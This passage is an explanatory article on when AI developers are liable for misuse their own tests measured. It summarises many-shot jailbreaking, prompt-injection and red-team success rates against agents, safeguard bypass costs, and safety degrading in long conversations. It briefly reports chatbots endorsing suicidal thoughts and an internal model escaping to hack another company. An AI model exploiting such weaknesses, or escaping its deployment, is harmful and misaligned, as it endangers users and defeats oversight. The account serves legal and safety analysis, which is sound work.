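# Developer liability for releasing AI features whose misuse is known and measured to grow

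## What does it mean for misuse to be known and measurable, and which laws could apply?

Developer liability for AI misuse is the question of when a company that builds an AI system must pay for harm that somebody else did with it. The question is hardest when the company's own tests had revealed the risk. Developers try to misuse their systems before release, and the results sometimes show that misuse succeeds more often as a feature grows or as people use it more heavily. The developer can then release the feature, with or without extra protection, or hold it back. American courts would judge that choice mainly under tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for an injury. The most relevant European Union laws are the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets safety and transparency rules for AI systems and models, and the Product Liability Directive,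 Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including software.

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, described such a warning in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (April 2024), which reported that harmful answers became more frequent, along a predictable curve, as the permitted input grew longer. Since the start of 2023 the longest input that a language model would accept had grown from about the size of a long essay to, in some models, several long novels. The company wrote that a shorter limit would entirely prevent this misuse, but it preferred a remedy that let users keep the benefit of long inputs. Extra training only delayed the failure. A filter in front of the model did much better, and in one test it cut the share of successful attempts from 61% to 2%, though Anthropic was still studying how much such filters reduced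 the model's usefulness. A clean fix was hard to find partly because the models also improved at harmless tasks along the same kind of curve, which suggested that the danger and the benefit had the same source.

### Features, misuse and misuse trends

A feature is any capability or setting that a developer can extend, restrict or withdraw without replacing the whole system, such as maximum input length or access to a web browser. Misuse is use of an AI system to do harm, or in a way its developer forbids. The two only partly overlap, since a usage policy may forbid a harmless request, and testers will still count the model's compliance as a failure. Testers report a misuse success rate, which is the share of test attempts at misuse that get a harmful result. A safeguard is anything that makes misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, filters, usage limits or account monitoring.

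A misuse trend is a measured relation between misuse and something the developer controls or can observe, such as input length, number of attempts, model size or time since release. A trend supports a forecast, while a single success rate only describes a system on the day of the test. Anthropic found in 2024 that a measure of a model's resistance to misuse followed a power law in input length, so multiplying the length by a given factor changes the measure by a constant factor. A developer with such a curve can use results at moderate lengths to estimate the effect of raising the input limit. It also matters whether the developer controls the variable. A developer sets the input limit and can cap attempts per account, at least roughly, but cannot control what attackers learn in the months after release.

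The developer's power to respond also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's or a partner's servers, so the developer can change or withdraw it after release. For example, Anthropic restored access to its Claude Fable 5 model in the summer of 2026 with a new filter that blocked one known bypass in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that make up the trained system, and nobody can recall the copies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that developers cannot patch weaknesses in such copies and that users can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse.

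### What testers measure now

Some of the most detailed public figures come from system cards, in which developers describe a new model and its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 dates from September, and the company announced an upgrade in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that November. Some of the September card's results concern attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In these attacks, an outsider tries to turn someone else's agent against its user. Gray Swan, a security firm, assembled 1,804 such attacks in 37 scenarios and estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed at least once within a given number of attempts.

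| Model, in order of release | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The table shows that attacks succeed more often with repeated attempts (reading across) and less often against newer models (reading down). Other companies' models did worse on the same attacks. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded in 9.2% of cases against the strongest of those models and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of them.

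Repeated attempts raise the chance of success partly through arithmetic. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For Opus 5, with *p* at 0.4%, the formula gives about 5.8% after 15 attempts, fairly near the measured 4.8%. But the formula can also mislead badly. VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operated a computer screen. A single attempt to hijack the agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth. Presumably some of the test situations were easy to exploit and others very hard. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, so even a very high rate may apply to only one way of using the product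 and be of little use to a court assessing another.

The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on the attacker, as tests of Fable 5.1 as a coding agent show. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 scenarios and allowed it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. An additional safeguard reduced those figures to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger attacker, which succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against the same model without the additional safeguard. Anthropic called this a stress test. The attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test, while real attackers usually do not know their target's set-up and risk detection each time they try. This is a fair objection to treating 56.87% as a forecast, but it does less to weaken the comparison between safeguards, since the same attacker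 was tested against the model with and without them.

The figures do not all move the same way from one model generation to the next. Anthropic sent single harmful requests to its models through the programming interface, without the standing instructions that a finished product normally adds. The share of harmless responses fell from 96.94% for Fable 5 to 94.67% for Fable 5.1. In the consumer app, where such instructions apply, both models scored about 99.5%. Most app users would therefore not have encountered the decline, but businesses that build on the bare model were more exposed to it. Anthropic's reviewers also graded strictly. Much of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5, the release before it, came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the request and then add practical detail, often while discouraging use.

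Some apparent trends come from changes in the test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from the card for Opus 5 that the attack success rate within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test had fallen to 2.0%, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In the September card, the figure for Opus 5 is 4.8%. By then, Gray Swan's set had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the testers had changed the conditions to match what users encounter. The two figures for Opus 5 therefore don't show that its misuse more than doubled.

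The UK AI Security Institute instead measures the effort needed to get past safeguards. Its testers have found a way past those of every system they have examined, and the answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards. However, the expert time they needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas, and progress elsewhere was slower. The testers found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation). They attributed the strength of safeguards mostly to the work a company had put into them. This finding would make it harder for a developer to argue that weak safeguards are unavoidable in a capable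 model.

The effort needed to misuse a model can be expressed in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. A court may find a price easier to grasp than a percentage, because it helps show who could afford the attack.

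Safeguards can also fail in long conversations, even without a skilled attacker. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about ChatGPT users in acute distress, acknowledges that safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gives the example of a chatbot that first points a suicidal user to a hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI thus admitted a misuse trend but did not quantify it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI later put an updated model's reliability at over 95% in longer and harder conversations. In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI still described recognizing risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

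Anthropic's September figures show a similar difficulty. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.30% of single risky requests through the programming interface, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer simulated conversations, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. In the consumer app, it did so in 94% of the longer conversations. The gap between 99.30% and 60% does not measure how much safeguards weaken as conversations lengthen, because graders held the long conversations to a different standard, under which one poor answer fails the whole conversation. The gap between 60% and 94% is more informative because both figures come from the same kind of test on the same model, and the main difference was a set of written instructions that the developer could add or leave out.

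### From a successful test to an injury

None of these numbers counts injuries. To get from a misuse success rate to the harm a feature can be expected to do takes three more quantities, and a rough formula shows how they fit together:

expected loss = *A* × *s* × *h* × *L*

Here *A* is the number of attempts at misuse in the field over some period, *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *h* is the chance that a success leads to an injury, and *L* is the average loss when an injury occurs. To judge a feature, one would compare the result with and without it.

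Developers often know *s* well, within the limits described above, because they choose the test requests, see every answer and can repeat the test as often as they like before release, at modest cost.

*A* is harder to measure. The operator of a hosted model can monitor traffic, but it sees only alarms. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. The share of sessions with real attempts could therefore be well below the share that triggered safeguards. But some attempts trigger no alarm, and those are the most likely to have succeeded. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what happens on other people's machines.

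There is rarely any figure for *h*. The UK AI Security Institute warned that compliance in its tests may not indicate risk, because a model may comply with a dangerous request but give an answer that is wrong or that a beginner could not use. The information may also be freely available elsewhere. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, public information that gave no meaningful help toward real harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between public information and meaningful help is sound. Even when an answer is correct and new to the person who asked, that person still has to act on it, and nobody can ethically run an experiment through to actual harm to measure how often that happens.

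Real-world incidents don't supply the missing data either. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a victim whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of an AI system. She may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system. Several models may also have played a part. Contract testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and got no complete cyberattack from it alone. Four of their sessions produced a working attack, but with decisive help from a second, weaker model, and Anthropic expects that less capable models could do about as well unaided. The victim of a real attack produced this way would have trouble showing that it depended on Fable 5.1.

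The UK AI Security Institute compared people without scientific training who used leading models to others who had only the internet. The odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This measure is much closer to real danger than a count of compliant answers because it shows what people can do with the help, but a written protocol is still several steps short of an injury.

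Courts routinely put a value on deaths, injuries and stolen money, so past awards give a usable range for *L* when the harm is a common kind. Any estimate of *L* for a disaster on a scale nobody has seen is a guess.

Even when *s* is measured precisely, uncertainty about *h* can make the estimate of expected loss very imprecise. Anthropic's 2024 filter reduced *s* by a factor of about 30. In an invented example, one expert puts the chance of injury per successful misuse at one in a thousand and another puts it at one in ten million, so their estimates of expected loss differ by a factor of 10,000. Disagreements of that order are easy to imagine. A comparison between two designs is less sensitive to *h*. If the filter leaves everything else unchanged, it removes about 97% of the expected loss from that kind of misuse, whichever expert is right. But a filter might stop casual users and leave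 the determined ones, who succeed more often and are probably more likely to do harm. The fall in the success rate would then overstate the fall in danger.

In self-harm cases, *h* is less obscure than usual because the person who asks is also the person hurt, and the conversation usually survives as a record. The parties can still dispute whether the chatbot's answers caused the injury, but they know which system was involved and what it wrote.

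### The laws in outline

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. An injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a kind of loss for which courts award damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that the general duty does not depend on a contract. A company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including strangers who never used the product. Courts treat breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of carelessness and give considerable weight to a failure to follow industry standards.

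In one of their hypothetical cases, a company releases a powerful model without carefully checking how people might misuse it and without reasonable safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to build a destructive computer worm, which would not have been possible without the model or if it had decent safeguards. They think it plausible that the company is liable under existing law. A developer that has measured a misuse trend is in a different position because it did check. The question is then whether it acted reasonably in going ahead despite what it found, rather than whether it should have checked. In practice, answering that often means weighing the expected harm against the burden of preventing it.

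Strict product liability is liability for harm caused by a defective product, without proof of carelessness. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, distinguishes three kinds of defect in its Restatement, an influential but non-binding summary of judge-made law. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design in a particular unit, such as a cracked brake line in one car. The nearest AI equivalent might be a server on which an installation error has disabled the filter meant to protect every user. A design defect is a danger that courts find unacceptable in the design shared by every copy. An input limit so long that it defeats the safeguards would be a design defect if a court found the danger excessive. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings that would have let users avoid a danger, such as a failure to tell business customers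 that they need to add their own safety instructions to the bare model.

Product liability is most clearly strict for manufacturing defects, because the maker is liable however careful it was. For design and warnings, American courts commonly ask whether the maker's choices were reasonable, which is close to a negligence test. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore describe product liability as a mixture of standards that varies from state to state. It applies only if an AI system is a product, and in 2024 they judged that software on its own usually did not count as one. Courts have considered the question again since. Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it conceivable that advanced AI development could qualify one day, but courts rarely add new activities to this category.

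Under safety regulation, by contrast, a legislature or agency sets requirements in advance, and a public authority checks compliance and penalises breaches, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The AI Act is the main example in Europe. In the United States, unless the legislature has provided otherwise, a court may still find a developer negligent even if it obeyed every regulation.

Compensation and fines depend on different facts. Damages go to the injured person, who has to prove the injury and connect it to the developer. The amount follows the loss, although American courts sometimes add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. The defendant's ability to pay also limits damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a company little extra reason to guard against a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. A fine goes to the government on a scale set by the legislature,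 and the authority has to prove only that the developer broke a rule. If a developer broke such a rule by releasing a feature despite a steep upward trend in misuse, it could owe a fine before anyone was harmed. The fine would not compensate the woman with the stolen bank login, who has no means of tracing her loss to a model.

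## Is an AI feature a product, and can the developer claim immunity?

Strict liability applies to products. Someone harmed by a service, such as a doctor's treatment, or by information, such as a mistake in a cookbook, usually has to prove negligence. AI features fit awkwardly into these categories because a company distributes a chatbot as software, but runs it continuously on its own servers and gives the customer mostly words.

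Courts have long hesitated to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a guide to wild mushrooms, ate a poisonous kind and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly because the threat of strict liability could deter people from sharing ideas. It contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had classed as products because pilots use them as tools. It also suggested in passing that software that fails to work as designed might be a product. A chatbot's advice about a mushroom resembles the book's contents, but a filter meant to block dangerous answers is closer to the charts because it serves as a tool.

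The test for design defects is close to negligence, but treating an AI feature as a product can shift the burden of proof to the developer. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a standard California jury instruction on design defects. Under that instruction, a plaintiff who shows that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In an ordinary negligence claim, the plaintiff has to prove carelessness. If the evidence for and against a longer input limit were evenly balanced, the developer would therefore lose under the product instruction but win a negligence claim. Product liability also reaches every business in the chain of distribution, so a company that resells a model under its own brand could be liable for a defect it did not create.

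The Restatement defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. Other things, such as electricity, qualify if they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor who also worked on the 2024 paper with van der Merwe, considers it unsettled whether software meets that definition. In 2023, a federal judge in California accepted that particular functions of social media platforms could be products or parts of products, while a state judge in Los Angeles held that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. The EU's new directive explicitly defines software as a product, and the AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would do the same for AI systems.

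### What the court decided in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters modelled on figures from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

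The court held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She objected to sexual conversations and to characters' remarks about suicide, which are matters of content. She also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material, and had characters imitate human mannerisms, all of which the court treated as design choices. It reasoned that even if conversations had ultimately harmed the boy, they were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

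The court drew support from *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial judge had classed Lyft's app as a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. Nobody in that case objected to any idea the app conveyed, so it was easy to separate the app's design from its content.

Design is harder to separate from ideas in a chatbot, because nearly every harmful answer depends on some design choice. Taken literally, the court's reasoning would eliminate the exception for ideas. Under a narrower test, a claim might count as a design claim only if the plaintiff can describe the safer design without specifying what the model should have written. A lower input limit, a cap on attempts and an age check would all meet that test. It is less clear that better refusal training would, because the improvement consists of different words from the model. Under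 this test, a developer that raised an input limit even though measured misuse was growing would face a clearer design claim than one whose model performed poorly on tests of single harmful requests.

The court also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app to the public and were in a position to control that risk. Her complaint also contained many allegations that they knew of the danger. Her claims about missing warnings and deceptive characters survived, as did her claim that Google, where the company's founders had developed an earlier chatbot, had aided the wrongdoing. The court accepted that her allegations about Google, including that its own staff had studied the dangers of its models, could, if true, support an inference that Google actually knew the app was defective. The court dismissed only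 one of the contested claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

In refusing to dismiss the case, the judge did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury could consider either question and before any appeals court had reviewed the order. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from a free-speech organisation, explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

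Commentators disagree about how much the order settled. Tech Justice Law, which helped bring the suit, finds several important holdings in it. Ramakrishnan also reads it as holding that chatbots are products, though his summary omits the condition about ideas and expressions. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, was more sceptical and suggested that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope. The court said it was not prepared to decide the speech question "at this stage", but it attached no such reservation to its ruling on product status. That ruling is one trial judge's view of Florida law, and no other court has to follow it.

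### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

A much larger set of cases is under way in California. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to group twelve suits against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. OpenAI supported the grouping, but the plaintiffs in two of the cases opposed it.

The first eight suits, which the petition for coordination covered, allege that ChatGPT has design defects, that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing and that the company failed to warn consumers of the risks. According to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four include a claim of negligence per se, in which the plaintiff relies on the breach of a statute to show carelessness. All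 four cite California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also cites the manslaughter statute.

The plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's human-like mannerisms, excessive agreement with the user, pressure to keep talking, round-the-clock availability and a memory that stores intimate details. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes other allegations about what ChatGPT wrote, including that it endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. Under the distinction in *Garcia*, the memory feature is plainly design, and the endorsement of suicidal thoughts is at least partly content. Excessive agreement is harder to classify because it is a general tendency that the developer can measure and reduce through training, but users encounter it only as words.

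In its February order, the court found the cases complex and suitable for coordination, and it halted further challenges to the pleadings until a judge took charge of the whole group. It did not address whether ChatGPT is a product or whether an immunity protects OpenAI. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, reported from a July hearing that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more. On October 16, Tech Justice Law announced three new suits that it expected to join the group, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Neither account mentions a ruling on the product or immunity question.

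In suits over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If it argues the same in San Francisco, it can cite the 2023 Los Angeles ruling on social media, although one California trial judge's ruling does not bind another judge.

A federal judge might reach the question first. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes two cases about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The state case concerns her death and the federal case concerns his, and both include claims for strict liability and negligence. In April the federal judge declined to wait for the state proceedings because he had substantial doubt that they would resolve everything in the federal case.

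### Section 230: hosting and generating

If OpenAI persuades a court that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, it still has to answer the negligence claims. An immunity is more valuable to a developer because it could defeat both the negligence claims and the claims that depend on ChatGPT being a product.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts instructions for making a poison on a forum, a victim generally cannot sue the forum over the post. The protection does not extend to a company's own content, and under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it. When a chatbot writes the instructions, the words come from a system that the developer built and trained,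 so the developer seems at least partly responsible for creating them.

A developer claiming immunity under Section 230 can argue that the model recombines text that other people wrote, on a subject the user chose. This argument is strongest when a search feature quotes a web page word for word and weakest when a model writes a long original answer. Character.AI's user-made characters fall in between, though Garcia alleged that they too relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. The defendants in her case mostly made arguments about the First Amendment and the meaning of "product", so the court's order offers little guidance on Section 230. At a 2023 hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written text would fall outside Section 230's protection, but the Supreme Court resolved that case without interpreting the statute.

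Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid the dispute over authorship by suing over a feature's design. In 2021, the federal appeals court for the western states decided *Lemmon v. Snap*, a case about a Snapchat filter that let users display their speed on a photo or video. Three young men had died when their car ran off the road after travelling at more than 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened the filter shortly before. Parents of the victims alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for recording a speed above 100, and that Snap knew or should have known this from news reports, a petition and earlier crashes.

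In *Lemmon v. Snap*, a lower court dismissed the parents' suit under Section 230, and the appeals court reversed. The appeals court reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as the maker of a dangerous product, and that Snap could have met its duty to design a reasonably safe one without moderating what its users posted. Snap had also created the speed filter itself. A claim that a developer raised an input limit after measuring the effect on misuse is similar, because the developer sets the limit and can lower it without judging any user's message. *Lemmon* would therefore help a plaintiff even if the court treated a model's answers as someone else's content.

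Calling a claim a design claim is not enough to avoid Section 230. In 2025 the same appeals court held that the statute barred a design claim against the dating app Grindr by a man who had used the app as a minor and met adults who assaulted him. The claim depended on Grindr's role in connecting users and carrying their communications. A person talking to a chatbot is usually not communicating with another user, so chatbot plaintiffs have a good reason to distinguish their cases from that one.

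### The First Amendment: speech and design

The constitutional argument is more serious because the developer does not have to show that somebody else wrote the words. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that a chatbot's output is speech and that its users have a right to receive it. The court agreed that a company may assert its customers' rights, as a beer seller did in a 1976 Supreme Court case about a law that barred young men from buying weak beer. But it said the defendants had failed to explain why words put together by a language model are speech.

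The defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media, both of which receive First Amendment protection. The court replied that they had to show how chatbots resemble those media, and that the resemblance that matters is in expression. It drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about platforms that moderate posts. She wrote that a company makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts with a particular viewpoint, but asked whether the same is true when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the tool to identify them. The court thought Character.AI's output was, for the moment, more like the second situation, since no person had chosen the sentences.

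FIRE objects that this analysis was cursory and that courts have rejected similar claims against other media on First Amendment grounds for decades. The objection has force because someone who asks a chatbot to explain a political theory receives ideas, whether or not a human selected each sentence, and the right to receive ideas belongs to the reader. The court left the defendants free to make that argument later. OpenAI has since raised a First Amendment defense in the Florida State University litigation, where a victim's widow disputes it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

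Plaintiffs can reply that they object to the company's conduct in building the system. The strength of that reply depends on which safeguard they say was missing. A cap on input length applies to every subject, so a court that faulted a developer for raising the cap would not be disfavouring any message. But a filter works by subject matter, so a developer could argue that a court requiring one is deciding what the model may write. The speech defence is weakest for agents, because when an attacker hijacks an agent and it transfers money or deletes files, the victim is complaining about that action, not about anything the agent wrote.

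Even if a court classed a model's output as speech, that would not protect all of it. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed the families of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. A developer that has measured growing misuse knows that some users will succeed in misusing the feature, but it normally wants them to fail. A plaintiff relying on *Rice* would therefore have to explain why knowledge should be enough without intent.

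### When nobody sells the model

Plaintiffs can still sue for negligence when a court decides that a technology is not a product. The Los Angeles judge who found that social media platforms were not products also held that neither federal immunity nor the First Amendment barred the negligence claims in that case. Ramakrishnan argues that plaintiffs will often have to rely on negligence even if courts accept that AI models are products, because product liability applies only to those who sell or otherwise distribute products commercially.

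Open-weight release is Ramakrishnan's most difficult case. If a developer publishes a model's parameters to gain a commercial advantage, such as more demand for something else it sells, a court could arguably call the release a commercial distribution. If the developer has no such motive, Ramakrishnan thinks product liability almost certainly does not apply. The general duty to take reasonable care still applies, unless a court makes an exception on policy grounds.

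A model can also be dangerous without a public release. A developer might consider a model too dangerous for the public but give a copy to an outside tester it hasn't properly checked, and a criminal on the tester's staff might steal it. Or an employee might steal the model from the developer's poorly protected servers. Ramakrishnan compares this with a 2008 decision in which Florida's highest court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal use.

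A company can also cause harm with a model it uses only internally. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, an unreleased model promotes the company's chatbots on message boards, where it reinforces a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks the brother. The brother has no product claim because the company never distributed the model. Ramakrishnan also notes that an internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company.

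Courts could interpret distribution broadly enough to cover some of these cases, but that could also expose people who build on a developer's model to liability. Suppose a hobbyist downloads a free open-weight model with a dangerous defect and builds it into an app for the public. If the developer's free release counted as distribution, the hobbyist's app probably would too, and the hobbyist could be liable for a flaw that only the developer was equipped to find.

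Ramakrishnan has a different objection to applying product law to models on ordinary commercial release. He argues that a design claim directs jurors to the finished product, when the failure may lie in how the company tested or supervised it. Training sets a model's parameters by automated trial and error, so there may be no design decision to criticise. If staff failed to act on warnings about a suspicious account, a different model design would not have helped. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor and prominent defender of product liability for AI, replies that plaintiffs can cite choices about data and testing in a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks that instructing jurors on the design claim would distort how they weigh those choices, even if they also consider a negligence claim.

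His objections do not apply equally to every misuse trend. Product liability law fits a paid, hosted feature whose misuse succeeds more often with longer inputs, because the company distributes the feature commercially and a lower input limit is an obvious alternative design. A free version probably also counts as commercially distributed, since the Restatement covers businesses that provide products to promote their other commercial activity. If misuse rises with the number of attempts per account, or with time since release, the dispute is more likely to be about monitoring, and negligence fits better.

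Developers of open-weight models benefit from both the gap in product law and the difficulty of proving which model an attacker used, which is greater when no company server has logged the use. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. Negligence law somewhat offsets this incentive, because a court can treat publishing the parameters without adequate reason as careless in itself.

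## How would a court weigh a feature's usefulness against its measured misuse?

Whether a plaintiff sues for negligence or for a design defect, she usually has to persuade the court that the developer could have prevented the harm at a reasonable price. The best-known way of making that comparison comes from a shipping accident. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore, and a federal appeals court had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to omit a precaution if its burden, *B*, is less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

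*B* < *P* × *L*

A popular AI feature may cause many injuries or none, so *P* is better read as the expected number of injuries in a year. In the earlier formula for expected loss, that number is *A* × *s* × *h*. *B* covers everything the developer and its users give up for the precaution, including the legitimate uses it blocks.

Written this way, the formula assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk, which few safeguards do. Economists and many lawyers therefore prefer a marginal version, which applies to one added safeguard at a time:

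Δ*B* < Δ(*P* × *L*)

A court would weigh the extra cost of a safeguard against the extra harm it would prevent, given the protection already in place. A developer with one good filter may therefore reasonably decline to add a second.

Courts rarely calculate whether a feature's usefulness outweighs its misuse. According to Ramakrishnan, a standard California instruction tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. But the same considerations guide the argument. Chief Justice Guerrero of California restated them in August 2026, in an opinion published alongside Justice Groban's in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). She wrote that a manufacturer must balance how likely and how grave the harm is against the burden of a precaution that would avoid it.

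A developer has only a limited defense in the fact that its competitors take no more care than it does. In an earlier case about tugboats without working radios, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a new safety device.

### Three tests for a defective design

Under section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff normally has to identify the alternative and show that it was practical when the company distributed the product. Someone hurt through a feature that accepts very long inputs could propose a shorter limit. If the developer had sold an earlier version with that limit, it would struggle to argue that the alternative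 was impractical, and the dispute would move to what users would have lost under the shorter limit.

The Restatement's commentary leaves open an exception for products so dangerous and of so little use that the maker should be liable even if no safer design exists. Ramakrishnan doubts that this helps plaintiffs much, because courts reserve it for products of very low social value. It might cover an app whose only function was to make sexual images of real people without their consent, but it would not cover a general-purpose model that millions of people use for work.

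Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California case about a construction loader, the maker must prove that a design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how grave and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and the consumer. The court put the burden on the maker partly because the maker usually knows most about these technical matters. That reasoning applies with some force to a developer that has run thousands of misuse tests and published only a summary.

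Under *Barker*, a plaintiff can also win on the consumer-expectations test by showing that the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. This test suits some AI cases well. Someone who buys an agent to manage her email does not expect it to follow instructions in a stranger's message, and she can argue this without a cost study. The developer could reply that no informed buyer expects perfect resistance to such attacks, and that people tolerate software in which one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

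The test works badly when the victim did not buy or use the product. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which a federal appeals court dismissed a design claim against a maker of fertiliser that a third party had turned into a bomb. The plaintiffs could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect, and the court did not consider what the people near the bomb were entitled to expect. A court could make the same mistake with an AI model that works as its subscribers expect but helps one of them attack a hospital's computers.

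A plaintiff may plead both negligence and a design defect, and the two claims often succeed or fail together. A California appeals court held in *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998) that a jury could not find a car's design free of defects and still find that the company had designed it negligently.

### An invented example

Every figure in this example is invented. People try to misuse a feature ten million times a year, and 20% of the attempts, or two million, succeed. One success in 100,000 leads to an injury, and the average injury costs $5 million. The expected annual harm is 20 injuries, or $100 million.

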